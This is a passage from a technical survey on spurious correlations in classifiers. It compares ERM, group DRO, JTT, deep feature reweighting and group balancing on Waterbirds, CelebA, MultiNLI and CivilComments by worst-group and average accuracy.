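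### What ERM learns first

Early in training, the ERM network on Waterbirds behaved almost like a rule that uses only the background, which would have an average accuracy of 95% and a WGA of zero. The network must have correctly classified at least 72% of waterbirds on water, because a network that failed on all of them could average no more than 78%. It had therefore learned both majority groups while it still misclassified 93% of its worst group. By the same arithmetic, the early CelebA network correctly classified more than half of blond women but only a quarter of its worst group.

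Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, tracked the order in which a network learned to distinguish common and rare classes in a small set of handwritten digits. Two of the four classes had 100 training images each and the other two had 10. With the standard loss, the network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40 and common from rare classes by step 150, but it separated the two rare classes only at step 183. When the loss gave the rare classes more weight, the network learned all three distinctions more evenly, by about step 70.

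They explain the order with a simplified network that has a squared loss and freely adjustable features. The matrix of labels splits into components, one for each kind of distinction, and each component has a singular value $s$, which measures how strongly it is present in the data. If the weights start at a small scale $\varepsilon$, the network has by time $t$ learned a share of the component equal to

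$$\frac{e^{2st}}{e^{2st} + s/\varepsilon^2 - 1}.$$

This curve is S-shaped, and its rise time is roughly proportional to $1/s$. If the common classes have $R$ times as many examples as the rare ones, their singular values are about $\sqrt{R}$ times larger, so the network learns to separate the common classes about $\sqrt{R}$ times sooner. For $R=10$ that is a factor of 3.2, compared with 4.6 in the digit experiment.

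The digits had no spurious attribute, so the theory explains why a network learns rare examples late, but not why it might never learn them properly. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) reports a similar delay on CIFAR-10. When a subgroup made up 1% of the data, it took 157% more training to reach a 90% threshold with a ResNet-50 and 280% more with VGG19. Unlike the worst group in CelebA, the subgroup did catch up on test images as well as training images.

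### Fitting minority images without generalizing

At convergence, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, but their worst-group test accuracy was only 60% on Waterbirds and 41% on CelebA. Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, plotted training and test accuracy by epoch for a ResNet-50 on CelebA. Test accuracy on the worst group levelled off at around 45%, far below training accuracy on the same group.

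Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, suggest why the improvement stops. In their simulation, a spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples and is easier to learn than the core feature. The classifier starts with the spurious feature, which soon gives it nearly perfect accuracy on the majority. What it does next depends on whether each example also carries its own random noise:

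- Without noise, it can reduce the remaining loss only by shifting weight to the core feature, and it ends up accurate on new minority examples.
- With noise, it can use the noise to memorize each minority example. The loss falls to zero, and nothing pushes the classifier toward the core feature any more.

They also prove a version of this for linear classifiers. In the limit of a very large training set, if the spurious feature is strong enough relative to the noise, the classifier predicts the attribute instead of the label on almost every new input. The networks above correctly classified 40% to 60% of their worst group, so they had also learned a good deal about the core feature.

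Preventing memorization does not by itself raise worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, ERM networks could no longer fit all the training images, and their worst-group test accuracy fell to 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA. Their accuracy on the worst group's training images was only 35.7% and 40.4%, respectively. An ERM network that can't fit every training image fails first on the minority images, because they add little to the average loss.

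A ResNet-50 that You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained on Waterbirds was somewhere in between:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

Accuracy falls from training to test by about 12 points in each minority group and by at most 1.4 points in the majority groups, which is consistent with some memorization. But most of the minority-group error was already present on the training images. Memorization can explain only the gap between training and test accuracy, so it isn't the main reason this network failed.

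### Models compared at the same epoch

The moon-shaped curve that Liang and colleagues found also appears among models trained for the same number of epochs. The curve shows differences between models at one stage of training, and the researchers say they did not study how a single model's accuracies change during training.

Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy (WGA) can rise together across models but move in opposite directions as each model trains. Suppose that after 5 epochs three models have average accuracies of 90%, 92% and 94% and WGAs of 50%, 56% and 62%. By epoch 25, each has gained one point of average accuracy and lost four points of WGA. Plotting WGA against average accuracy for the three models gives a line with the same upward slope at either epoch, so neither plot shows that WGA fell during training. A developer choosing among finished models needs a plot that compares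 models, and one deciding when to stop training needs a plot that follows a model across epochs.

### Late declines in reweighted training and group DRO

In the ERM results above, WGA rose or stayed level as training went on. It falls more often with methods that give rare examples extra weight. The clearest case is group DRO on CelebA, where WGA fell from 88.3% to 41.1%, the same as that of the converged ERM network.

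The extra weight stops mattering once a network fits every training image, as in the theory of large models. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's model, weighted and unweighted training proceed at different speeds but reach the same solution. Group DRO similarly loses its advantage because a network with almost no loss on any training image also has almost no loss on the worst group. On Waterbirds, however, converged group DRO kept a 17-point lead over ERM, so the two methods don't always reach the same solution.

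Balancing the classes can also cause worst-group accuracy (WGA) to decline. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) saw WGA fall during training on CivilComments, and their class-balanced networks finished at 61.4%. For comparison, they list an earlier result of 78.9% for class reweighting with early stopping.

In a 2024 study, LaBonte and colleagues traced this decline to the method used to balance the classes. They fine-tuned a ConvNeXt-V2 for 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on CelebA, and a BERT for 20 epochs on CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments, the two benchmarks with the most uneven classes, when the researchers sampled the smaller class more often or gave it more weight in the loss. It ended no higher than without balancing.

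The researchers believe the networks overfit the minority group within the smaller class. Over 20 epochs of balanced sampling on CelebA, a network trains on each photograph of a blond person about 67 times and on each of the others about 12 times. Only 1,387 of the photographs of blond people show men, the minority group in that class. The CelebA runs were also about three times as long as usual, so a developer with a standard schedule might stop training before the worst of the collapse.

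Discarding images from the larger class avoids the repetition, and it gave the best worst-group accuracy on CelebA (74.1%). It hurt worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds because landbirds on water belong to the larger class and the procedure discarded about 70% of them.

### What retraining the last layer recovers

Izmailov and colleagues applied deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer, to early-stopped and final checkpoints from group DRO and from training with class or group weights. On several datasets, worst-group accuracy (WGA) had fallen substantially by the end of training, but after DFR the early and final checkpoints did about equally well. This suggests that the late decline in WGA did not come from losing the features that represent birds or hair color, since retraining the last layer could not restore them.

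In most of their group DRO runs, the last checkpoint had a low WGA, and DFR raised it considerably. DFR did not improve the best early-stopped checkpoints, except on satellite images, where the data used for retraining also came from later years. So the best checkpoints already weighted their features about as well as a new last layer could. For ERM, training length also made little difference to WGA after DFR.

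Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining the last layer on held-out data did not improve on ERM when those data had the same group balance as the training set. The recovery in worst-group accuracy therefore comes from balancing the groups, not just from using new images or training the last layer again.

These results are good evidence that information about the core feature survives, but weaker evidence that only the last layer gets worse. Earlier layers could amplify the background signal late in training, and a new last layer would correct for that too. Nanfack and Belilovsky searched a trained CelebA network for the few neurons on which each minority training image depended most. Removing the neurons found for one image raised test WGA in about 75% of cases, so some of the harm may come from earlier layers.

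### Finding minority examples during and after training

Early in training, an ERM network gets most minority images wrong, so its errors help to identify them. Liu and colleagues found that worst-group examples were 2.2 to 15.9 times as common among an early model's errors as in the training set, depending on the benchmark. Some robust training methods use these errors. The errors become less useful as the network fits the remaining images, and they are less reliable when worst-group accuracy starts high and falls later, as it can with balanced classes.

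Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found a signal that is still there after training has converged. Kumar blurred each Waterbirds training image and checked whether the network's prediction changed:

| Group | Training images | Share with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
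| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The test flagged 462 images, of which 169 belonged to a minority group. Waterbirds on land were about seven times as common among the flagged images as in the training set, within the range Liu and colleagues found for early errors. The test doesn't require group labels or a choice of epoch.

Kumar attributes the result to the network memorizing the minority images one by one, which makes its predictions on them fragile. But blurring removes the bird's fine detail and leaves the background colors mostly intact, so a network that properly recognized the bird and gave it more weight than the background would also change its prediction. Kumar's network was right on 57% of new waterbirds on land, so it can't have relied on memorization alone. A perturbation that left the bird sharp and changed something else would better distinguish the two explanations.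 The result also comes from one dataset and one training run. Preliminary tests suggested that the signal is weaker at earlier checkpoints, but Kumar did not measure this systematically.

### Learning rates

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can change which feature a network relies on. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) compared learning rates on synthetic images, Waterbirds and CelebA in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. In one synthetic set, each image contains a dim digit that determines the label and a brighter digit that agrees with the label in 97.5% of the training images. Networks trained at high rates relied more on the dim digit and were more accurate when the brighter digit disagreed with the label.

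They attribute the effect to confident mistakes on the minority. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example pulls on the network's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Take a training set with 5% minority examples and a network that follows the cue. If it is only mildly confident, with $p=0.7$ on the majority and $0.3$ on the minority, the minority supplies about 11% of the total pull. If it is very confident, with $p=0.99$ and $0.01$, the minority supplies 84%. A large learning rate may bring a network to the confident state early, before it has memorized the exceptions. (These numbers are an illustration and not measurements from the study.)

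Tuning the learning rate is unlikely to fix ERM's low worst-group accuracy on CelebA. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* reports this accuracy for a grid of learning rates and weight decays, and only two combinations exceeded 60%.

### What early stopping selects

Early stopping keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score, so the result depends on which score is used. If a developer chose between the two stages in Sagawa and colleagues' results by average accuracy, and validation scores were close to the test scores, they would pick the converged group DRO network on all three benchmarks. WGA would then be 9 points lower on Waterbirds, 47 lower on CelebA and 11 lower on MultiNLI than if they had chosen by WGA.

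On each benchmark, the stage of training with the higher average accuracy under ERM also has the higher worst-group accuracy (WGA), but on CelebA the average barely differs between the two stages. The 16-point gain in WGA adds only about 0.14 points to the average, less than the average's standard error. Once the average has levelled off, small random changes determine which checkpoint has the highest average, and that checkpoint's WGA could be almost anywhere in the range the network passes through.

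Early stopping on worst-group accuracy (WGA) requires group labels for the validation data. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that group labels matter most for this kind of model selection and much less for training. WGA is also noisy, so Pham and colleagues averaged group errors over the last ten epochs. CelebA's validation set has only 182 blond men, so the checkpoint with the highest validation WGA probably scored well partly by chance, and its test WGA will tend to be lower.

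Some published comparisons use a different stopping rule for each method. For some datasets, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) used the ERM checkpoint with the highest average accuracy and the group DRO checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy. In one case, the ERM checkpoint came from the second epoch and the group DRO checkpoint from the first. Part of the gap between the two methods could therefore come from the difference in stopping rules.

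## Trials of group-robust training methods

Training methods designed to protect the worst group raise worst-group accuracy (WGA) on all four benchmarks and usually lower average accuracy by a few points. Among ERM models, by contrast, those with lower average accuracy mostly have lower WGA too. But much of the published WGA gain comes from using group-labeled validation data to choose hyperparameters and stopping points, and ERM benefits almost as much when tuned the same way.

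### Group DRO

Group DRO replaces the average loss that ERM minimizes with the loss of the worst group. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average training loss on group $g$ for a network with parameters $\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta),$$

where $q$ is a set of non-negative group weights that add up to 1. The two forms are equal because the largest possible weighted average puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. The second form is easier to train with, since the weights can shift gradually instead of jumping from group to group. Sagawa and colleagues found that gradual updates made training more stable. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

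1. Pick a group $g$ at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that example and $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the network to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to $q_g$.

Suppose the weights start out equal, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the losses stay fixed at the invented values below. In one round, the algorithm draws each group once. The weight of waterbirds on land first rises from 0.25 to $0.25 \times e^{0.15} = 0.290$. Dividing by 1.071, the sum of the four new weights, then gives 0.271.

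| Group | Loss | Weight at start | After one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 25% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 0.8 | 25% | 25.3% | 24.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.5 | 25% | 27.1% | 48.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.3 | 25% | 24.0% | 14.7% |

After ten rounds, waterbirds on land have almost half the weight, although they make up 1.2% of the training images. In real training, their loss would fall as the network learned to classify them, and weight would begin to shift to whichever group then had the highest loss.

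The algorithm needs a group label for every training example, but the labels don't have to be perfect. In one CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes. Training on the resulting 64 groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when they used the correct groups.

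### Why group DRO needs strong regularization

Group DRO loses much of its advantage once a network fits every training example. The group losses are then all close to zero, so the group weights barely change.

Sagawa and colleagues raised the weight decay penalty from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 76.9% to 84.6% on Waterbirds and from 41.1% to 86.7% on CelebA. Under the same penalty, ERM networks misclassified mainly minority images, whereas group DRO kept its training accuracy above 93% in every group. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, but stopping training early did.

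Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and testing. On Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and 1.0 for the largest, landbirds on land. The researchers therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size in training and $C$ is a tuned constant. With $C=2$, the best value on the Waterbirds validation data, this adds 0.27 to the smallest group's loss and 0.03 to the largest group's. The adjustment raised WGA from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised WGA by only about one point.

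### Reweighting and subsampling

A simpler approach is to fix the group weights in advance. *Group reweighting* gives every group the same total weight, for example by sampling each group equally often. *Group subsampling* discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. On Waterbirds, that leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. Both methods need group labels for the training data. Balancing only the classes doesn't require group labels, but it leaves the spurious attribute correlated with the label.

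Group reweighting uses fixed weights, so it can't adjust to how difficult a group turns out to be. In the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, both a few points below group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, slightly below ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the weights emphasized the rare group too strongly at the expense of the others.

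If the loss is a convex function of the parameters, minimizing the average loss with some fixed set of group weights provably gives the same solution as minimizing the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't meet this condition. In a small counterexample with two data points and a non-convex loss, the best compromise has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a loss of 1.0 on one of the points. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the original problem.

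Group subsampling depends much less on regularization than group reweighting and group DRO do, as the theory of large models suggests. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy over the four benchmarks fell by 12 points for group reweighting, 10.3 for group DRO and 1.5 for group subsampling.

### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) is a method for training data without group labels. It uses the mistakes of a first network to guess which examples need more weight:

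1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs, so that it can't memorize the training set.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the *error set*.
3. Add extra copies of the error set to the training data, so that each of its examples appears, say, 50 times.
4. Train a second network with ERM on the enlarged dataset.

Liu and colleagues report how often each Waterbirds group appears in the error set, which implies that the set has about 257 images. It includes 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Counting each image in the error set 50 times would raise the share of waterbirds on land in the training data from 1.2% to 14%.

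About 53% of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, a majority group. The researchers think this is because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing these images from the error set lowered WGA from 86.7% to 80.7%, while swapping each image in the error set for a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. JTT therefore seems to work mainly by changing the balance of groups and classes, not by finding particular images that are hard to learn.

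The method is sensitive to timing. On Waterbirds, it worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse when training was much shorter or longer. Updating the error set too often during the second stage lowered WGA, from 88.6% with an update every 50 epochs to 72.1% with one every 20.

### Deep feature reweighting

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is based on the idea that an ERM network already has useful features but combines them badly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds by replacing the backgrounds of test images with plain gray. An ERM network's WGA was 73.8% with the usual backgrounds and 93.7% with gray ones. A network trained without minority images scored only 38.4% with the usual backgrounds but 94% with gray. On gray backgrounds, both networks could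 therefore recognize the birds nearly as well as a network trained and tested on gray backgrounds, which scored 95.5%.

DFR then works as follows:

1. Train a network on the ordinary training data with ERM.
2. Discard its last layer and use the remaining layers to compute features for the validation images.
3. Keep all the validation images from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
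4. Fit a logistic regression from the features to the labels. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the weights, sets many of them to zero.
5. Repeat the last two steps with ten random draws, average the resulting weights, and use them as the new last layer.

The only setting to tune is the penalty strength. The researchers choose it using half of the validation data, then fit the final layer on all of the validation data.

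ImageNet pretraining may explain much of the Waterbirds result, but the researchers also trained small networks from scratch on images whose top half was an easy but spurious cue and whose bottom half, the core feature, determined the label. In most cases a new last layer could recover the core feature, even from networks with a worst-group accuracy of zero. The exception was when the label was perfectly correlated with a very simple cue, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the core feature was a photograph of a car or truck.

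### Gains and costs

The methods differ in which group labels they need:

| Method | Group labels in training data | Use of group labels in validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Needed for every example | Tuning |
| Group reweighting or subsampling | Needed for every example | Tuning |
| Class reweighting or subsampling | Not needed | Tuning |
| JTT | Not needed | Tuning |
| DFR | Not needed | Retraining the last layer, and tuning |

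The next table gives average accuracy followed by WGA. The first three columns of scores come from Liu and colleagues and the last two from Kirichenko and colleagues, who trained their own ERM networks.

| Benchmark | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | ERM (baseline for DFR) | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 93.3% / 86.7% | 93.5% / 91.4% | 98.1% / 74.9% | 94.2% / 92.9% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 88.0% / 81.1% | 92.9% / 88.9% | 95.3% / 46.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% |
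| MultiNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 78.6% / 72.6% | 81.4% / 77.7% | 82.8% / 65.9% | 82.1% / 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% / 57.4% | 91.1% / 69.3% | 88.9% / 69.9% | 92.1% / 55.6% | 87.2% / 70.1% |

Dividing the loss in average accuracy by the gain in WGA gives a rough price for each method. These are the points of average accuracy lost per point of WGA gained, relative to ERM from the same paper:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
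|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Group DRO | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| DFR | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

On every benchmark, group DRO and DFR lose similar amounts of average accuracy for each point of worst-group accuracy (WGA) they gain. JTT loses more per point on CelebA and MultiNLI, although its MultiNLI ratio is unreliable because its WGA rose by only 4.7 points. On CivilComments, JTT nearly matches group DRO's WGA and loses less average accuracy. Group DRO was at a disadvantage there because it can't handle overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues had to train it on the four coarse groups and test it on the sixteen overlapping ones.

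The accuracy trade-off also depends on which ERM model is the baseline. The group DRO scores on the first three benchmarks are identical to those in Sagawa and colleagues' paper, so they were probably copied from it. Measured against that paper's ERM networks, group DRO's trade-off falls to 0.13 on Waterbirds and 0.05 on CelebA, and rises slightly to 0.12 on MultiNLI.

These results are far from the trend among ERM models. In the survey of 78 CelebA models, WGA rose by 3.9 points for each point of average accuracy. Group DRO lost 2.7 points of average accuracy, which on that trend would have lowered WGA by about 11 points, but its WGA rose by 42 points. Average accuracy therefore can't be used to compare the WGA of an ERM model with that of a robust one.

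### Simple balancing with equal tuning

For each method and benchmark, Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, ran each five times, and chose the best combination and epoch by worst-group accuracy (WGA) on the validation data. The table shows the resulting test WGA. The last column shows the lower mean they got when they chose by average validation accuracy instead.

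| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Mean, chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Class subsampling | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Group reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
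| Group subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Among the methods that use training group labels, the only statistically significant difference was group DRO's lead on MultiNLI. Group subsampling did as well as the others on Waterbirds while training on only 224 images. It took a median of 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for group DRO. Among the methods without training group labels, class reweighting did at least as well as JTT overall and has fewer settings to tune. Class subsampling did worst, perhaps because it can discard many of the few minority examples.

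The ERM results are the most surprising, because Liu and colleagues also tuned ERM for WGA but reached only 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, compared with 85.5% and 79.7% in the later study. The later study's best CelebA setting used a weight decay of 0.1 and a batch size of 128. Sagawa and colleagues had used the same two values with a learning rate ten times smaller, and measured a WGA of 37.8%. ERM on CelebA therefore seems very sensitive to its other settings and to the choice of epoch.

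A new method can look much better than ERM only because its developers searched more widely for good settings. In the 2021 comparison, JTT's mean WGA over the four benchmarks was 16 points higher than ERM's. In the later study, which tuned both methods equally, the lead was 0.6 points. That study did not report average accuracy, so we can't tell how much of it the well-tuned ERM networks lost or where they would fall on the plot.

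### What group-labeled validation data contributes

The last two columns of the table allow a rough estimate of how much of the improvement comes from model selection. With ERM, selecting models by WGA instead of average accuracy raises the mean by 15.6 points, from 57.9% to 73.5%. Switching from ERM to group DRO adds another 7 points. About 70% of the combined 22.6-point gain therefore comes from group labels in the validation data rather than the training method. The order of the two changes hardly matters, because group DRO gains 14.9 points from the same change in selection criterion.

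Liu and colleagues found a similar effect for methods designed to work without training group labels. They tested JTT, LfF (Learning from Failure) and CVaR DRO. LfF also uses a deliberately biased network to find difficult examples. CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss over a fixed share of the training examples, those that currently have the highest loss.

| Method | Waterbirds WGA, tuned for average | Waterbirds WGA, tuned for WGA | CelebA WGA, tuned for average | CelebA WGA, tuned for WGA |
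|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned for average accuracy, JTT had about the same worst-group accuracy as the ERM networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence with default settings (60.0% and 41.1%). Almost all of JTT's advantage therefore depends on a validation set with group labels. Tuning for average accuracy tended to select longer training and weaker weight decay, which let networks fit the minority examples individually.

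The validation set doesn't have to be large. On Waterbirds, JTT reached a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 86.9% when Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the validation images, 119 in total. When they kept a twentieth, which would include only about seven waterbirds on land, WGA fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set is still 993 images, and WGA did not fall.

DFR trains the last layer on the validation labels, which gives it an advantage over methods such as JTT that use them only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should use them to improve the model as well as to choose its settings. That seems like reasonable advice for developers, but a comparison between DFR and JTT is then partly a comparison of how they use the same data.

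### ERM features compared with group DRO features

Group DRO could raise WGA by learning better features or by combining the same features in a better way. To test this, Izmailov and colleagues applied DFR to networks trained with ERM and with group DRO. Before retraining, WGA on Waterbirds was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO with early stopping. Afterwards it was 91.1% for ERM and 90% for group DRO. The remaining difference is about one standard error, so the test does not show that either method learned better features.

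The other datasets gave similar results. After retraining, none of the robust methods beat ERM by more than one or two points. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged ERM, because the researchers tuned group DRO for WGA but used shared default settings for ERM. Group DRO therefore seems to raise a model's position on the plot mainly by giving less weight to the spurious feature. This also fits the tighter trend the same researchers found across architectures after DFR.

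Strong regularization seems to act in the same way. On CelebA, an ERM network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy of the settings tried, about five points below the best, but it had the highest after DFR. Weight decay had reduced the last layer's reliance on gender without improving the network's features for hair color.

A developer who wants a high WGA may therefore be able to train an ordinary network and collect a small balanced set to retrain its last layer, rather than train the whole network with a robust method. The choice of network and pretraining data would then matter more than the choice between ERM and group DRO.

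### Recent methods

Newer methods have mostly tried to reduce the need for group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) proposes neural classification trees, which use early mistakes much as JTT does. The network first learns one output per class. The method then splits each class into an "easy" branch, for training examples the network classified correctly, and a "hard" branch for the rest, and trains the network to predict the branches too. These steps can be repeated to make a deeper tree. At test time, the highest-scoring branch determines the class and indicates whether the input resembles the hard examples.

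The tree sent 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men, both minority groups, to its hard branches. The method chooses the tree's depth by the lowest validation accuracy among the groups it has found, so this step needs no group labels. Garg and colleagues say its worst-group accuracy matches or approaches the best of eight earlier methods.

Their theory assumes that the first network predicts the spurious attribute almost perfectly. They calculate that minority images would then make up about 72% of its mistakes on Waterbirds. The share in JTT's error set was only about 46%, because so many of the mistakes were waterbirds on water. JTT's first network evidently relied on class frequency as well as background, so a hard branch may contain many majority-group examples from the rarer class.

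Two specialized classifiers can provably have a lower worst-case error than any single classifier, by 14.6 points in a Gaussian example with a strong spurious feature. But the proof assumes that each one handles only its own subgroup. In practice, a tree that routes examples to the classifiers has to choose a branch without knowing the subgroup, so it may not achieve that gain.

Older methods are still strong competitors. For comparison on Waterbirds, Garg and colleagues list WGAs of 90.7% for group DRO and 92.1% for DFR. Their average accuracy for DFR is 96.7%, 2.5 points above the figure in the original DFR paper, although their WGA is slightly lower. The average accuracy that a method gives up can thus vary considerably between published versions of the same result. On CivilComments, the best WGA in the 2026 comparison by Jo and colleagues was about 73%, only four points above group DRO.

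### When minority examples are very scarce

The standard benchmarks provide at least a hundred validation examples from each group, but a developer who draws validation data from a skewed source may have only a few. Delzer and Bender tested this situation in their 2026 reproducibility study. For most datasets, they used 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images in each minority group. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch with ERM and then tried to correct them with five methods.

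Of the four benchmarks, the trial included only CelebA hair color. It used two versions made for the trial, one with two minority groups and one in which only blond men were rare. The table gives group-balanced accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy (WGA) for the original network and four of the methods.

| Method | Two minority groups | One minority group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.7% / 38.2% | 76.2% / 40.6% |
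| DFR | 73.1% / 35.8% | 76.9% / 41.8% |
| Group DRO | 73.0% / 39.4% | 77.2% / 43.0% |
| RR-ClArC | 74.5% / 55.8% | 78.6% / 66.1% |
| CFKD | 79.1% / 52.1% | 87.2% / 67.9% |

DFR and group DRO hardly changed worst-group accuracy. The smallest test group has 165 images, so the standard error is almost four points and none of their changes is distinguishable from zero. RR-ClArC and CFKD did much better. RR-ClArC finds a direction in the network's features that represents the spurious attribute and penalizes the network for responding to that direction. CFKD alters images until the network changes its prediction, then asks a teacher for the correct labels. It adds the images that the network misclassified to the training data.

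The comparison is somewhat uneven. CFKD's teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked. DFR had to use 32 images from the original training set, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, which left almost nothing for a new last layer to learn from. DFR did much better on a dataset of ovarian follicle images, where it had 93 training images per group for retraining and raised WGA from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method.

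Choosing between models was also difficult. Delzer and Bender selected most of the corrected networks by group-balanced validation accuracy. With two images in a group, one mistake changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the balanced average by 12.5. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 80% and 60% on a minority group, and their errors are independent. On two validation images, the better model would score higher only 46% of the time, the two would tie 39% of the time, and the worse model would score higher 15% of the time.

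Some of the results seem to come from such accidents. In a second CelebA task, the networks had to detect smiles, and the spurious attribute was an artificial watermark. Group DRO's WGA was 4.8% with the correct group labels but 40.8% with labels from an automatic method, even though only 6 of the 30 images that method assigned to one minority group belonged there. Delzer and Bender think the tiny validation groups most likely caused such fluctuations. Collecting a few dozen more minority examples for validation might therefore help a developer more than switching to another training method.

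## Does higher worst-group accuracy have to cost average accuracy?

Robust training usually lowers average accuracy by a few points, but some ways of raising worst-group accuracy (WGA) do not. There is a trade-off even for the best possible classifier if the core features are imperfect and the average is weighted by the training set's group shares. Developers can trade average accuracy for WGA in a trained network by moving its decision threshold, which on CelebA reproduces most of the gain from robust training. However, a network with better pretraining sometimes beats a weaker, robustly trained one on both measures.

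### The best possible classifier

Suppose a photograph shows a bird on land, and a waterbird is ten times as likely as a landbird to look like the one pictured. The best label still depends on how common waterbirds are among birds on land. The Waterbirds training set has 62 landbirds for each waterbird on a land background, while the test set has only 3.5.

| Group mix | Landbirds per waterbird, on land | Probability of a waterbird | Best answer |
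|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 62 | 14% | Landbird |
| Test set | 3.5 | 74% | Waterbird |
| Equal groups | 1 | 91% | Waterbird |

The classifier with the highest training-weighted average accuracy therefore uses the background whenever the bird is ambiguous. When the groups are equal in size, the background does not predict the label, so using it no longer helps.

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, give the general rule. Let $y$ be the label, $z$ the spurious attribute, $p_s$ the training distribution and $p_t$ the one where the classifier will be used. If the images within each group look the same in both, then

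$$p_t(y,z\mid x) \propto \frac{p_s(y,z\mid x)}{p_s(y,z)}\;p_t(y,z).$$

Dividing by the old group shares and multiplying by the new ones replaces the influence of the old shares with that of the new. The best label is the one with the highest probability summed over all values of $z$.

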